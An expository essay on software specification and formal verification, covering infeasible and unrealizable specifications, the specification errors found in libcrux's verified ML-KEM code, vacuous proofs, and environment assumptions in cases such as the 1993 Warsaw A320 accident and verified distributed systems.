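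The refinement calculus is a method for deriving programs from specifications. It puts both in one language, and the developer moves from specification to code in small steps, each of which must refine the version before. Strengthening a postcondition always counts as refinement, because whatever satisfies the new condition also satisfies the old one. The calculus therefore allows miracles, which are specifications that no code can satisfy. Morgan discusses these infeasible programs in his textbook *Programming from Specifications* and works through the integer square root as a case study.

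The same task shows how a developer can go wrong without breaking a rule. Suppose all the variables are natural numbers and the postcondition is that r² is at most x and (r + 1)² exceeds x. The condition r² = x implies both clauses, so replacing the postcondition with r² = x is a valid refinement. But the new specification is infeasible, and no further steps can turn it into code. Each later step may also be valid, so a developer who doesn't check feasibility could reason correctly for many pages without ever reaching a program.

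### Demands that depend on the future

A specification can be feasible even if no program meets it, because feasibility requires only that an acceptable output exists for each input, not that a program can find it. The halting problem, for example, requires the output 1 if the input is the text of a program that eventually stops, and 0 if it is the text of one that runs forever. Each such input has an acceptable output, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute the right output for all such inputs.

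A simpler obstacle arises in reactive systems, such as traffic lights and lift controllers, which receive inputs and produce outputs over time. Suppose a system receives one bit at each step and must output one bit before the next arrives, and the specification is "output now what the input will be next". If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, the outputs 1, 1, 0 are correct for the first three steps. For any sequence of inputs, the same sequence shifted one place earlier satisfies the specification.

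No program can do this, because it must choose each output before it receives the next input. If it outputs 0, the next input may be 1, and vice versa. Feasibility requires only that for every complete sequence of inputs, there is a suitable sequence of outputs. A reactive system must choose each output based only on the inputs so far, and its choice must work for every possible continuation.

A reactive specification is realizable if some system can meet it whatever inputs arrive. It is usually called satisfiable if at least one sequence of inputs and outputs meets it. The prediction example is satisfiable but unrealizable. The specification "output now what the input was one step ago" is realizable, because the system only has to remember one bit.

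Synthesis tools try to construct a system directly from its specification. They treat the task as a game in which an opponent chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. If the system has a strategy that always wins, the tool turns it into a program. If not, the tool can show the user a strategy for the opponent that defeats every system. In the prediction example, the opponent sends the opposite of the last output.

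A winning strategy for the opponent shows that something is wrong, but a long specification may contain dozens of clauses. Tools can narrow the search by removing clauses one at a time and testing whether the rest are still unrealizable. Suppose a controller shares one printer between two computers, and its specification has four clauses:

- **Promptness:** the controller grants every request in the step in which it arrives.
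- **Exclusivity:** the controller never grants the printer to both computers in the same step.
- **No surprises:** the controller grants the printer only to a computer that is requesting it in that step.
- **Lamp:** a lamp is on whenever a computer has the printer.

If both computers request the printer in the same step, the controller can't meet the specification. If the tool removes the lamp clause and the "no surprises" clause, the remaining two are still unrealizable. Removing either promptness or exclusivity makes the specification realizable, so those two clauses conflict.

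The user might then relax promptness to "in the same step or the next". But both computers could each send a single request in the same step and then stop. The controller can serve one immediately and must serve the other in the next step, when that computer is no longer requesting the printer. Promptness, exclusivity and "no surprises" now conflict when all three are required, although any two of them can be satisfied together. The tool finds the conflict each time, but only the user can decide which clause to give up.

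### Is too strong the safer mistake?

A specification that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak in two respects. Every program that verifies is one the user would accept, and a failed proof draws attention to the problem.

| Specification | Program the user would accept | Program the user would reject | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | verifies | may verify | none |
| Restrictive | may fail | fails | only if someone tries an excluded program |
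| Infeasible | fails | fails | every attempt fails |

A specification of this kind never certifies a bad program, as the argument claims, but the claim that its failures are visible is less convincing. A restrictive specification fails visibly only when someone writes one of the excluded programs. If the first attempt uses Newton–Raphson, it verifies against the specification that requires 17/12, and the user may never learn that a faster method would have been acceptable.

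Agarwal and colleagues note that when a specification is too strong, the verifier reports a failure on correct programs that it excludes. The programmer may then discard good code or contort it to fit the specification. Someone with a fast routine that returns 1.414 would have to add code to turn this into 17/12 to pass verification, which makes the program slower and the answer less accurate.

A feasibility check can sometimes show that a proof failed because the specification is wrong. If a prover shows that no integer r satisfies "r times r equals 2", the specification is wrong whatever the program does. The check can't detect a specification that is too restrictive but can still be satisfied. Only someone who knows what the user wanted can tell that 1.414 should be accepted as a square root of 2.

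Needless promises cause more trouble when the code changes. Perkins (2023), in *Specifications*, a set of university lecture slides, points out that programmers rewrite code and need to know which of its properties may change. Suppose the symbol table's contract promises that the nth name gets address n. Another programmer, working on a different part of the compiler, might use the newest address as a count of the names, and the verifier would accept this because it follows from the contract. If the table's programmer later leaves gaps between addresses, the table's proof fails. Loosening the contract repairs that proof but breaks the proof of the code that counts names, which the other programmer may have finished years ago.

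An infeasible contract can even let wrong code verify elsewhere in the program. If a square root function has the postcondition "r times r equals x", then when Verus checks a call with x = 2, it assumes that an integer r with r times r equal to 2 exists. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the calling code could be proved to do anything. Trying to verify the function itself would expose the mistake, but when the function belongs to an outside library, programmers often write a contract for it and have the verifier assume it without proof, so no error is reported.

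A programmer who is tired of failed proofs may repair an overly strong specification by loosening it too far, for example by narrowing the precondition. If the square root contract covers only perfect squares, "r times r equals x" becomes feasible, but a program may return anything for x = 2.

Another way is to add an exception to the postcondition. Dai and colleagues discuss a task that asks for the last position in a list whose element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. One specification omits the −1 case, so it allows no answer for [1, 2, 3] and is infeasible. The exception should allow −1 only when no element is smaller than the one before it. Adding just "or the result is −1" would allow −1 for every list.

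Dai and colleagues found that language models can make the same mistake without a failed proof to prompt them. They had a model write 30 specifications for this task, and only 5 were correct. The most common version, which appeared 8 times, allowed −1 even for lists that have such a position. Dai and colleagues also give a program that searches backwards from the end of the list but stops one position too early. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], it returns −1 instead of 1, and the loosened specification accepts the program.

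## Misspecification: wrong formulas in verified cryptography

Copying a single number into the wrong place can make a specification wrong, so that it allows bad programs and rules out good ones. This happened in libcrux, a Rust cryptography library from the company Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-KEM as the standard FIPS 203 in 2024. According to bshastry's *Roughly one in twelve*, the messaging app Signal uses the libcrux version and has about 40 million daily users.

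Cryspen's programmers write the code in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F*, a language for both programs and proofs. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues explain in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024) that they first prove that the code can't crash and then that its outputs satisfy a postcondition. For the main steps of the algorithm, the postconditions refer to a separate F* file that restates the standard's formulas. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, added this file in August 2024, and two of its formulas were wrong from the start. The security firm Symbolic Software reported them in February 2026 in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is another name for Cryspen).

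### A rounding constant from the line above

ML-KEM does arithmetic on whole numbers from 0 to 3328, each of which takes 12 bits. To shorten the ciphertext, the sender compresses many of these numbers to d bits each, which loses some detail. In the standard, decompression approximates the original number from a d-bit number y by multiplying y by q = 3329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The standard uses d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11.

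Integer division on a computer discards the remainder, so to round to the nearest whole number, a program must first add half the divisor. For example, 7/4 is 1.75, and integer division of 7 + 2 by 4 gives 2. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so the right amount to add is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The libcrux specification instead added 1664, which is the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3329. The compression formula comes just before the decompression formula in the same file.

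For d = 10 and y = 1, the specification computes (3329 + 1664)/1024, which is about 4.88, and returns 4. The correct calculation, (3329 + 512)/1024, is about 3.75 and gives 3.

| d | Input y | 3329y/2ᵈ before rounding | Standard | libcrux specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1664.5 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208.06 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.25 | 3 | 4 |
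| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 3.25 | 3 | 4 |

The specification and the standard disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but not when d is 11, although Symbolic Software writes that they do for all five values. When d is 11, the right constant is 1024, so the specification adds 640 too much before dividing by 2048. This changes the result only if the extra 640 brings the sum to or past the next multiple of 2048, which happens when 3329y + 1024 leaves a remainder of 1408 or more. Because 3329 is odd, each remainder from 0 to 2047 occurs exactly once as y runs from 0 to 2047, so the two formulas differ on exactly 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

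Some natural checks would have missed the error. For example, compressing a decompressed number should give back the original number, and with the wrong formula it always does. For d = 10, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 all compress to 1. The standard decompresses 1 to the middle number, 3, while the specification decompresses it to the largest, 4. For every d and y, the specification decompresses y to the largest number that compresses to y, so compression always recovers y. As with the round-trip theorem for lean-zip, the property is true and worth having, but it doesn't determine which number decompression should return.

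The choice matters because ML-KEM adds random noise when it encrypts. The sender decompresses each message bit with d = 1, which under the standard turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1665. Noise of up to about 832 in either direction leaves each bit readable. The specification instead turns 0 into 832 and 1 into 2496, and adding 1 to either number makes it compress to the wrong bit.

### One disagreement is enough

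The standard and the specification each allow exactly one output for each input. This is true of encryption too, if its random numbers count as part of the input. If the standard and the specification disagree on even one input, no program can both meet the specification and do what the user wants. For y = 2 and d = 11, for example, the standard requires 3 and the specification requires 4, so a correct program fails the specification and a wrong one can pass.

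This makes the error on 640 inputs as damaging to a proof as an error on all 2,048. It also means that a specification of this kind is either faithful or wrong, provided it covers the same inputs as the intended one. It can't be merely too weak, because it never allows a second answer, and it can't be merely too strong, because excluding the right answer means requiring a wrong one.

### A missing transform

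The second error is in the encryption formula. ML-KEM encrypts by multiplying polynomials with 256 coefficients each. Multiplying two of them directly takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 multiplications of coefficients. ML-KEM therefore uses the number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform, to convert each polynomial into a different list of 256 numbers. Multiplication takes much less computation in this form, and an inverse transform turns the product back into coefficients.

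A toy version with two coefficients shows what can go wrong. Suppose the transform turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), so its inverse takes half the sum and half the difference. We have a product that is (4, 2) in transformed form, and we need to add the ordinary list (1, 0). The inverse transform gives (3, 1), and adding (1, 0) gives (4, 1). If we skip the inverse, we get (5, 2), which is wrong even in transformed form, because (4, 1) transforms to (5, 3).

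The libcrux specification skipped the inverse in this way. FIPS 203 computes one part of the ciphertext as

v = NTT⁻¹(t̂ · ŷ) + e₂ + μ,

where t̂ comes from the public key, ŷ from the sender's random numbers, e₂ is noise and μ is the decompressed message. The specification left out NTT⁻¹ and added ordinary coefficients to transformed ones, which gives the wrong ciphertext for virtually all inputs. It applied the inverse correctly when computing the other part of the ciphertext, two lines earlier, and again in decryption, thirty lines later.

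The Rust code got both formulas right. A comment above the function that computes v mentions the inverse transform, but the formal postcondition beside it repeats the mistake. *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography*, by Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues, presented an earlier specification in another proof language, EasyCrypt, while ML-KEM was still a draft. That specification also had both formulas right. Its decompression formula divides real numbers and rounds the result, as the standard does, so it doesn't need a constant that could be wrong.

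### Proofs that nobody checked

If F* had compared the Rust code with the specification, the proof should have failed, because the code returns 3 where the specification requires 4. But the build settings made F* "admit" the encryption module, which means accepting it without checking its proofs. Programmers often do this temporarily while a proof is unfinished. The function that computes v was also marked "lax", so F* did not prove its postcondition. The library's status table still listed the module as fully verified.

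Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. That seems mistaken in this case, because correct code can't satisfy a wrong formula. In a later article, *The Verification Facade*, the firm confirmed by experiment that F* rejects code that violates its postcondition. Finishing the proofs would probably have exposed both errors, unless the programmer had changed the correct code to match the specification.

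The same gap hid a false lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) about unpacking 12-bit numbers. The lemma stated that every unpacked number fits in one bit, but the numbers can be as large as 4095. A programmer had apparently copied the 1 from the lemma for 1-bit numbers, in a change labelled "remove admit". By default, the build settings admitted this module, meaning they accepted it without checking its proofs, because the proofs were slow to check. Symbolic Software found no script or automated check that turned proof checking on for the module.

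Checking every proof would not have caught an error in the verification of libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes an F* definition of a processor instruction that should multiply x by y but multiplies x by x, so 3 times 5 gives 9. F* has no access to this definition when it checks proofs, and it assumes several statements about the multiplication without proof. Those statements describe correct multiplication, so the proofs can pass despite the conflict with the definition. The processor multiplies correctly, so the error affected the proofs and not the signatures.

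### The dispute over what "verified" meant

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software makes the wider case against Cryspen in *Verification Theatre* (2026, last revised in June), which lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, including missing checks around verified routines. The other four are the two ML-KEM formulas, the false lemma and the faulty multiplication. Kobeissi argues that Cryspen did not make clear where the proofs stopped, so users trusted code that no proof covered.

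Bhargavan (2026) responded to the first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, before Symbolic Software reported the wrong formulas. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that users must still test and review everything outside the verified modules. He stressed that a library that uses formal verification can still have bugs, and that libcrux was a young, pre-release library with only some of its code verified. He also said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely.

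His claim about verified code is consistent with the two ML-KEM formulas only in a narrow sense, because the running code was right and the proofs that should have linked it to the formulas had never been checked. But defending the claim this way means conceding Kobeissi's main point, because Cryspen had told users otherwise. Its description of the ML-KEM code, *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), listed the generic code for the high-level algorithms as formally verified. Bhargavan's post also says that all the code must be re-verified before Cryspen accepts any change to the library, which is hard to reconcile with a build that by default admitted some modules without checking their proofs.

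Kobeissi's wording is loose too, because he places the four errors in "formally verified specification and proof code", but a verifier checks the code, not the specification. Symbolic Software also concedes that hax verifies what it is claimed to verify for simple functions with bounded loops and precise specifications.

Bhargavan's account of an older library, HACL*, better shows what a wrong specification can do when the proofs are checked. HACL* contains 245,000 lines of verified F*, and Firefox and Linux use code generated from it. In nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs, which suggests that the verified code had followed the wrong specifications. The libcrux code, by contrast, stayed correct partly because nobody had forced it to match its specification.

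Two specification bugs in nine years is few for a library of that size, though it counts only the errors that someone noticed. Bhargavan says users more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that came with the library. That supports his view that verification narrows the search for bugs, but people still have to check the specifications.

Each ML-KEM formula needs a one-line fix. One should use 2ᵈ⁻¹ instead of 1664, and the other should apply the inverse transform before adding. Cryspen fixed two bugs in the running ML-DSA code on 4 March 2026, and Symbolic Software updated its article to say so, but recorded no fix for the ML-KEM formulas. *The Verification Facade*, which Symbolic Software published about two months after its first findings, still called the specifications wrong. On the libcrux project page, a "verified" badge means that most or all of the default code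 is verified, and the page refers readers to more detailed notes for each part.

### How another project describes its gaps

mlkem-native, a C version of ML-KEM that engineers at Amazon helped to launch, takes a different approach. Its repository on GitHub, pq-code-package/mlkem-native, includes a long document on how its proofs could mislead people. The document describes three gaps. Gap A is between the formal specification and what people actually want, gap B is between the formal model and the real system, and gap C is the risk that the proof tools themselves are faulty. The libcrux formulas belong in gap A.

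A tool called CBMC checks the C code for memory errors, overflows and similar faults, but the document says plainly that no machine-checked proof shows that this code computes what FIPS 203 requires. mlkem-native has no formal specification of ML-KEM as a whole, so the mistake in the formula for v could not have occurred there. Only the assembly routines have proofs that their results are correct, and a similar mistake could still occur in the specification of one of those routines.

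A correct specification can become weaker when programmers copy it into another tool. For one NTT routine, the assembly proof shows that the output equals the transform modulo 3329 and that every output number has absolute value at most 23,594. CBMC's contract for the same routine includes only the bound, so a routine that always returned zeros would satisfy it. Programmers keep the two specifications consistent by hand.

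The team also lists the failure that hid the errors in libcrux, a proof that exists but never runs in the project's automated checks. A script searches for contracts with no proof, but the team warns that the script could have faults too. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

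### Known answers

Symbolic Software could find the wrong formulas by reading because a public standard, FIPS 203, defines the correct output for every input. Cryspen tests its Rust code against standard test vectors, which pair sample inputs with their expected outputs, but evidently nobody had run them on the F* specification. Encryption uses both decompression with d = 1 and the inverse transform, so the specification would have produced the wrong ciphertext on practically any vector.

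The test would have been less reliable if the wrong constant had affected only the larger values of d. In ML-KEM-768, one of the standard's three versions, decryption uses d = 10, where the wrong constant shifts the decompressed numbers by 1 or 2, and d = 4, where it shifts them by 103 or 104. Decryption tolerates noise of about 832, so it would almost always recover the right message, and test vectors for the whole algorithm would probably pass. Testing decompression separately would expose the error, because an input of 0 gives 1 for d = 10 and 104 for d = 4, instead of 0.

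Barbosa and colleagues describe an executable specification that Cryspen already had in the libcrux repository, written in a simple subset of Rust that hax can translate into F*. They wrote the F* specification separately by hand to keep it short, and suggested that the translated version might replace it later. They also warned that writing a formal specification by hand could create a gap between the standard and the proofs.

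Microsoft's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, has specifications that people can run and read side by side with the standard. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe copying the standard's pseudocode into Lean line by line where possible, even when a shorter version would make the proofs easier. They then run the specification on official test vectors to catch misunderstandings and copying errors.

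They also prove properties the specification should have, for example that the NTT turns polynomial multiplication into the faster kind. Such proofs can catch errors on inputs that no test vector covers, if someone chooses the right property. In the EasyCrypt version, Barbosa and colleagues include a lemma that decompression with d = 1 maps the bits 0 and 1 to 0 and 1665. The wrong constant would have made this lemma false, but a lemma that compression reverses decompression would have held with either constant.

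All these checks treat the standard as the user's intent, but standards contain mistakes too. *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026) notes that NIST's page for FIPS 203 lists an issue that the agency plans to correct in a future revision.

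## Preconditions, assumptions about the world, and proofs that hold for no reason

The ML-KEM mistakes were in formulas for outputs. A specification also includes assumptions, such as preconditions on the inputs. Adding a clause to a precondition makes the contract weaker, because the program has fewer inputs to handle, whereas adding one to a postcondition makes it stronger, because fewer outputs are allowed.

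A verifier proves that for every input x, if the precondition P(x) holds, then the postcondition Q(x, M(x)) holds, where M(x) is the program's output. An "if A, then B" statement is true whenever A is false, so the program may do anything on an input that fails P. Suppose P₁ is stricter than P₂, meaning that every input that satisfies P₁ also satisfies P₂. Any program that meets the contract with P₂ then also meets the contract with P₁, but the reverse may not hold.

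The same goes for environment assumptions, which are statements about hardware, other software or the physical world that a proof takes as true. Adding assumptions to a specification reduces what it requires of the program.

### A good postcondition with a bad precondition

In the leftmost-search task, the user promises a sorted array, which may contain repeated numbers. Agarwal and colleagues give two faulty preconditions for it. One requires each element to be smaller than the next, which excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The other requires only that the array has the stated length, so it also allows unsorted arrays such as [3, 2, 3]. The table pairs each precondition with the faithful postcondition (the leftmost match, or −1 if k is absent) and shows which of three programs verify.

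| Precondition | Leftmost binary search | Binary search that stops at any match | Scan from the left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, repeats allowed | verifies | fails | verifies | faithful |
| Strictly increasing | verifies | verifies | verifies | too weak |
| Stated length only | fails | fails | verifies | too strong |

In a strictly increasing array no number occurs twice, so any match is the leftmost match. The search that stops at any match therefore verifies, although it returns position 2 for k = 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Someone who reads only the postcondition will find nothing wrong. Verus reports an error if verified code calls the function with an array that might contain repeats, but it gives no warning if the call comes from unverified code.

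The length check causes the opposite problem. In [3, 2, 3], the number 2 is at position 1. The leftmost binary search for 2 tests position 1, finds a value that is not below 2, and continues to the left. There it finds a 3 and reports that 2 is absent. The algorithm fails verification because of an array that the user never meant to search.

The scan satisfies the contract, but no program can establish that a number is absent from an unsorted array without reading every element. For 200,000 elements that means 200,000 reads, while a binary search of a sorted array needs about 18. So for a user who needs speed, this contract is wrong and not just too strong, because it allows the slow scan and rules out every fast search.

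A reversed inequality can also make a precondition wrong. If the author writes ≥ instead of ≤, the contract covers arrays in descending order. Some programs that fail on the user's ascending arrays then satisfy the contract, while programs that work on ascending arrays but not on descending ones violate it.

### When nothing satisfies the assumptions

Suppose someone writes the strictly increasing precondition as "for all positions i and j, the element at i is less than the element at j" and forgets "if i comes before j". When i and j are the same position, this requires a number to be less than itself. The task guarantees at least one element, so no valid array satisfies the precondition.

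If no input satisfies the precondition P, the formula "if P(x), then Q(x, M(x))" is true for every input, whatever the program M and the postcondition Q are. Every program then verifies against every postcondition, including "false", which no output can satisfy. A proof that holds only because its precondition is never met is called vacuous.

An author can turn this into a check by temporarily replacing the postcondition with "false". If the program still verifies, either the assumptions contradict each other or the program runs forever and the verifier doesn't require termination. If verification fails, the verifier may have missed a contradiction. Finding one input that satisfies the precondition rules that out.

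Contradictory preconditions at least cause errors when the verifier checks code that calls the function. A contradiction causes no such errors if it is in a contract that the verifier accepts without checking, like the impossible square-root contract for an outside library.

### Detecting vacuous results in model checking

Hardware engineers met this problem early because they use model checkers, tools that explore every reachable state of a finite model of a design. A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies the property "whenever a request occurs, a grant eventually follows". Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that a model checker shows a violating run when a property fails, but most tools give no evidence when a property passes.

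In the 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa proposed a systematic check for vacuous passes. A property passes vacuously in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would not change the verdict. Although there are infinitely many possible replacements, testing one is enough when the part occurs only once. In the example, the replacement for "a grant" that is hardest to satisfy is "false", which never happens. The property becomes "whenever a request occurs, something impossible eventually follows", which a design can satisfy only if no request ever occurs. If the property still passes, it would pass with any other replacement too, so the original pass did not depend on grants.

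If the altered property fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a run that contains a request. The original property holds on every run, so a grant follows the request in this one. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. An engineer can inspect it to judge whether the design behaves as intended. Beer and colleagues' method covered only a limited class of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much more expressive logic.

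Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that other studies later found engineers did not regard every vacuous result as a problem. For example, a controller might grant access to each computer in turn, whether or not anyone asks. Replacing "a request occurs" with "true" gives the property "at every moment, a grant eventually follows", which also passes. The original result is therefore vacuous in its request part, but the controller works well.

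Checking for some definitions of vacuity also takes a lot of computation, so an engineer can wait a long time for an uninteresting result. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on cases where the triggering condition never occurs, such as the design without requests. These cases seem much more likely to be mistakes.

A vacuity check finds only the extreme cases. The proof about the search program isn't vacuous, because many arrays are strictly increasing, but its precondition still excludes arrays the user needs.

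### Controllers that make their own assumptions fail

A reactive system can also make its own assumptions false. Its specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves in a certain way, the system will do its job". A synthesis tool looks for any strategy that makes this statement true, so it may produce a system that stops the environment from behaving as assumed instead of doing the job.

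Suppose a delivery robot shares a narrow corridor with people and can't get past them. The specification is that if everyone who enters the corridor eventually leaves it, the robot will keep making deliveries. The robot could wait for people to leave and then go through. It could also park in the only doorway while someone is inside. That person can then never leave, so the assumption is false and the robot has met its specification without making another delivery. Both strategies satisfy the specification, so a synthesis tool may return either.

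Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck found that synthesis tools often produce strategies of this kind. In *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), they require the system to always leave the environment able to do what the specification assumes it will eventually do. The robot may not trap anyone, because a trapped person can't leave. Their algorithm handles a widely used class of specifications with the same worst-case complexity as the usual method. In any environment that keeps to the assumptions of its own accord, the controller guarantees that both the assumptions and the intended behaviour hold.

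A specification's author could instead forbid the robot to stop in the doorway, but the robot might still be able to trap people at the other end of the corridor.

### Linking the program to the world

Most of what users care about is outside the program. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, relate the program to the world around it. In their terms, a requirement describes what the customer wants to be true in the world, while a specification describes only how the machine behaves where it meets the world. They are connected by domain knowledge, which is the set of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The developer has to show that the domain knowledge E and the specification S together imply the requirement R.

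Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The software can't detect entries. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The link depends on several facts about the turnstile:

- Every entry follows a push, and nobody can push again until the last visitor has gone in.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
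- At least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next, because hydraulic damping slows the barrier.

The specification no longer needs to mention entries. If the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the software must keep a locked barrier locked, and must lock an unlocked one within 760 milliseconds. Pushes then never exceed coins. Since entries never exceed pushes, entries never exceed coins.

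This argument also shows what could go wrong with correct software. If the damping wears out and a visitor can push again after half a second, the software may take 700 milliseconds to lock the barrier and still meet its specification. Someone can then get in without paying, even though the verifier has made no mistake.

Jackson and Zave allow a specification to constrain only what the machine controls, and to refer only to things that have already happened and that the machine can detect. The customer also wants everyone who has paid to get in, but the software can't ensure this, because a visitor might meet a police cordon or change their mind. Jackson and Zave settle for requiring that the machine not keep a paying visitor out. Zave describes a 1997 paper that developed the framework as showing that the environment "is the only thing" that matters for requirements.

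Domain knowledge varies in reliability. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates natural laws from hypotheses that may fail and from expectations about what people will do. His example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up. This suits a driver who wants to set off, but an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. Designers of a handbrake might well not think to study the air conditioning, and if they treat a faster engine as a sure sign that the driver wants to leave, the air conditioner could release the brake on a parked car.

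### The Warsaw landing

A false assumption about the world contributed to an accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the details.

An A320 slows down after landing with wheel brakes, spoilers that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and thrust reversers that redirect engine thrust forwards. Pilots need the spoilers and reversers on the ground, but using them in flight can be disastrous. In 1991, a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a reverser deployed in the air. The requirement is therefore that the spoilers and reversers work when the pilot selects them on the ground and stay closed in flight.

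The aircraft's computers can't directly detect whether it is on the ground, but they can measure how far the landing gear's shock absorbers are compressed and how fast the wheels turn. According to the accident report, the spoilers would extend only if both main shock absorbers were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would open only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

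The designers needed two pieces of domain knowledge to derive the requirement from these rules. Keeping the devices closed in flight requires that if an aircraft's sensors meet the conditions, it is on the ground. Making the devices available after landing requires the converse, that if an aircraft is on the ground, its sensors meet the conditions. The converse was false in Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the ground for about nine seconds without meeting the conditions.

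The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress enough to register until the aircraft had slowed down. Water on the runway probably also made the tyres slide from the start.

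| Time | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | right main wheels touch the runway |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | crew have selected full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | left landing gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | spoilers are fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | reversers reach full power |
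| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | aircraft leaves the runway |

The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed, and began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire.

The delay probably mattered a great deal. Once its brakes were working, the aircraft decelerated at roughly 2 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 170 knots takes about 1,900 metres, and 2,030 metres of runway remained when the right wheels touched down. Full braking from that moment might just have stopped it in time, though this rough estimate ignores how tyre grip changes with speed.

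The mistake was treating "on the ground" and "both shock absorbers compressed" as the same condition. Nothing in the report suggests that the software broke its rules, and a proof that it followed them would still have been valid on the day of the accident.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the aircraft's design as a factor that affected their actions. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The operating manual also did not explain how much extra runway a faster landing needs.

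The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override that would let pilots use the spoilers and reversers whatever the sensors measured. The override would replace the assumption about shock absorbers with the assumption that pilots know when they are on the ground. In Warsaw, the crew wrongly believed that both sets of wheels were down. An override would probably have helped them anyway, because the spoilers would have pressed the aircraft onto the runway. But it would also let a mistaken pilot open the reversers in the air.

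### Three verified distributed systems

Software has an environment too, made up of networks, disks and other programs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make the servers behave like a single machine, while Chapar gives the weaker guarantee that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

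Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that disturbed the network and the file system in ways the operating system permits, for example by duplicating messages. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | no rule that each request takes effect only once |
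| Verification tools | 3 | incorrect programs pass when the prover crashes |
| Layer between verified code and the outside world | 11 | a duplicated message overwrites newer data |

All 11 bugs in the last row arose because this layer, which is mostly unverified, did not behave as the verified code assumed. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. The network then delivered the "NA" message again, and a server applied it a second time. A third client could then see the reply but not the request that had caused it, which Chapar should prevent. Its developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network matches their model, but that doesn't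 help someone who runs Chapar on a real network.

Another assumption was harder to spot because nobody had written it down. Verdi crashed when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The failing function, which came from verified code, called itself once for every missing entry until it ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use at all.

The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it allowed a repeated request to be executed twice. Suppose a client asks the system to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. Most applications expect the counter to end at 6, but the specification also allowed 7. IronFleet's code handled repeats correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn that handling off, the program still verified.

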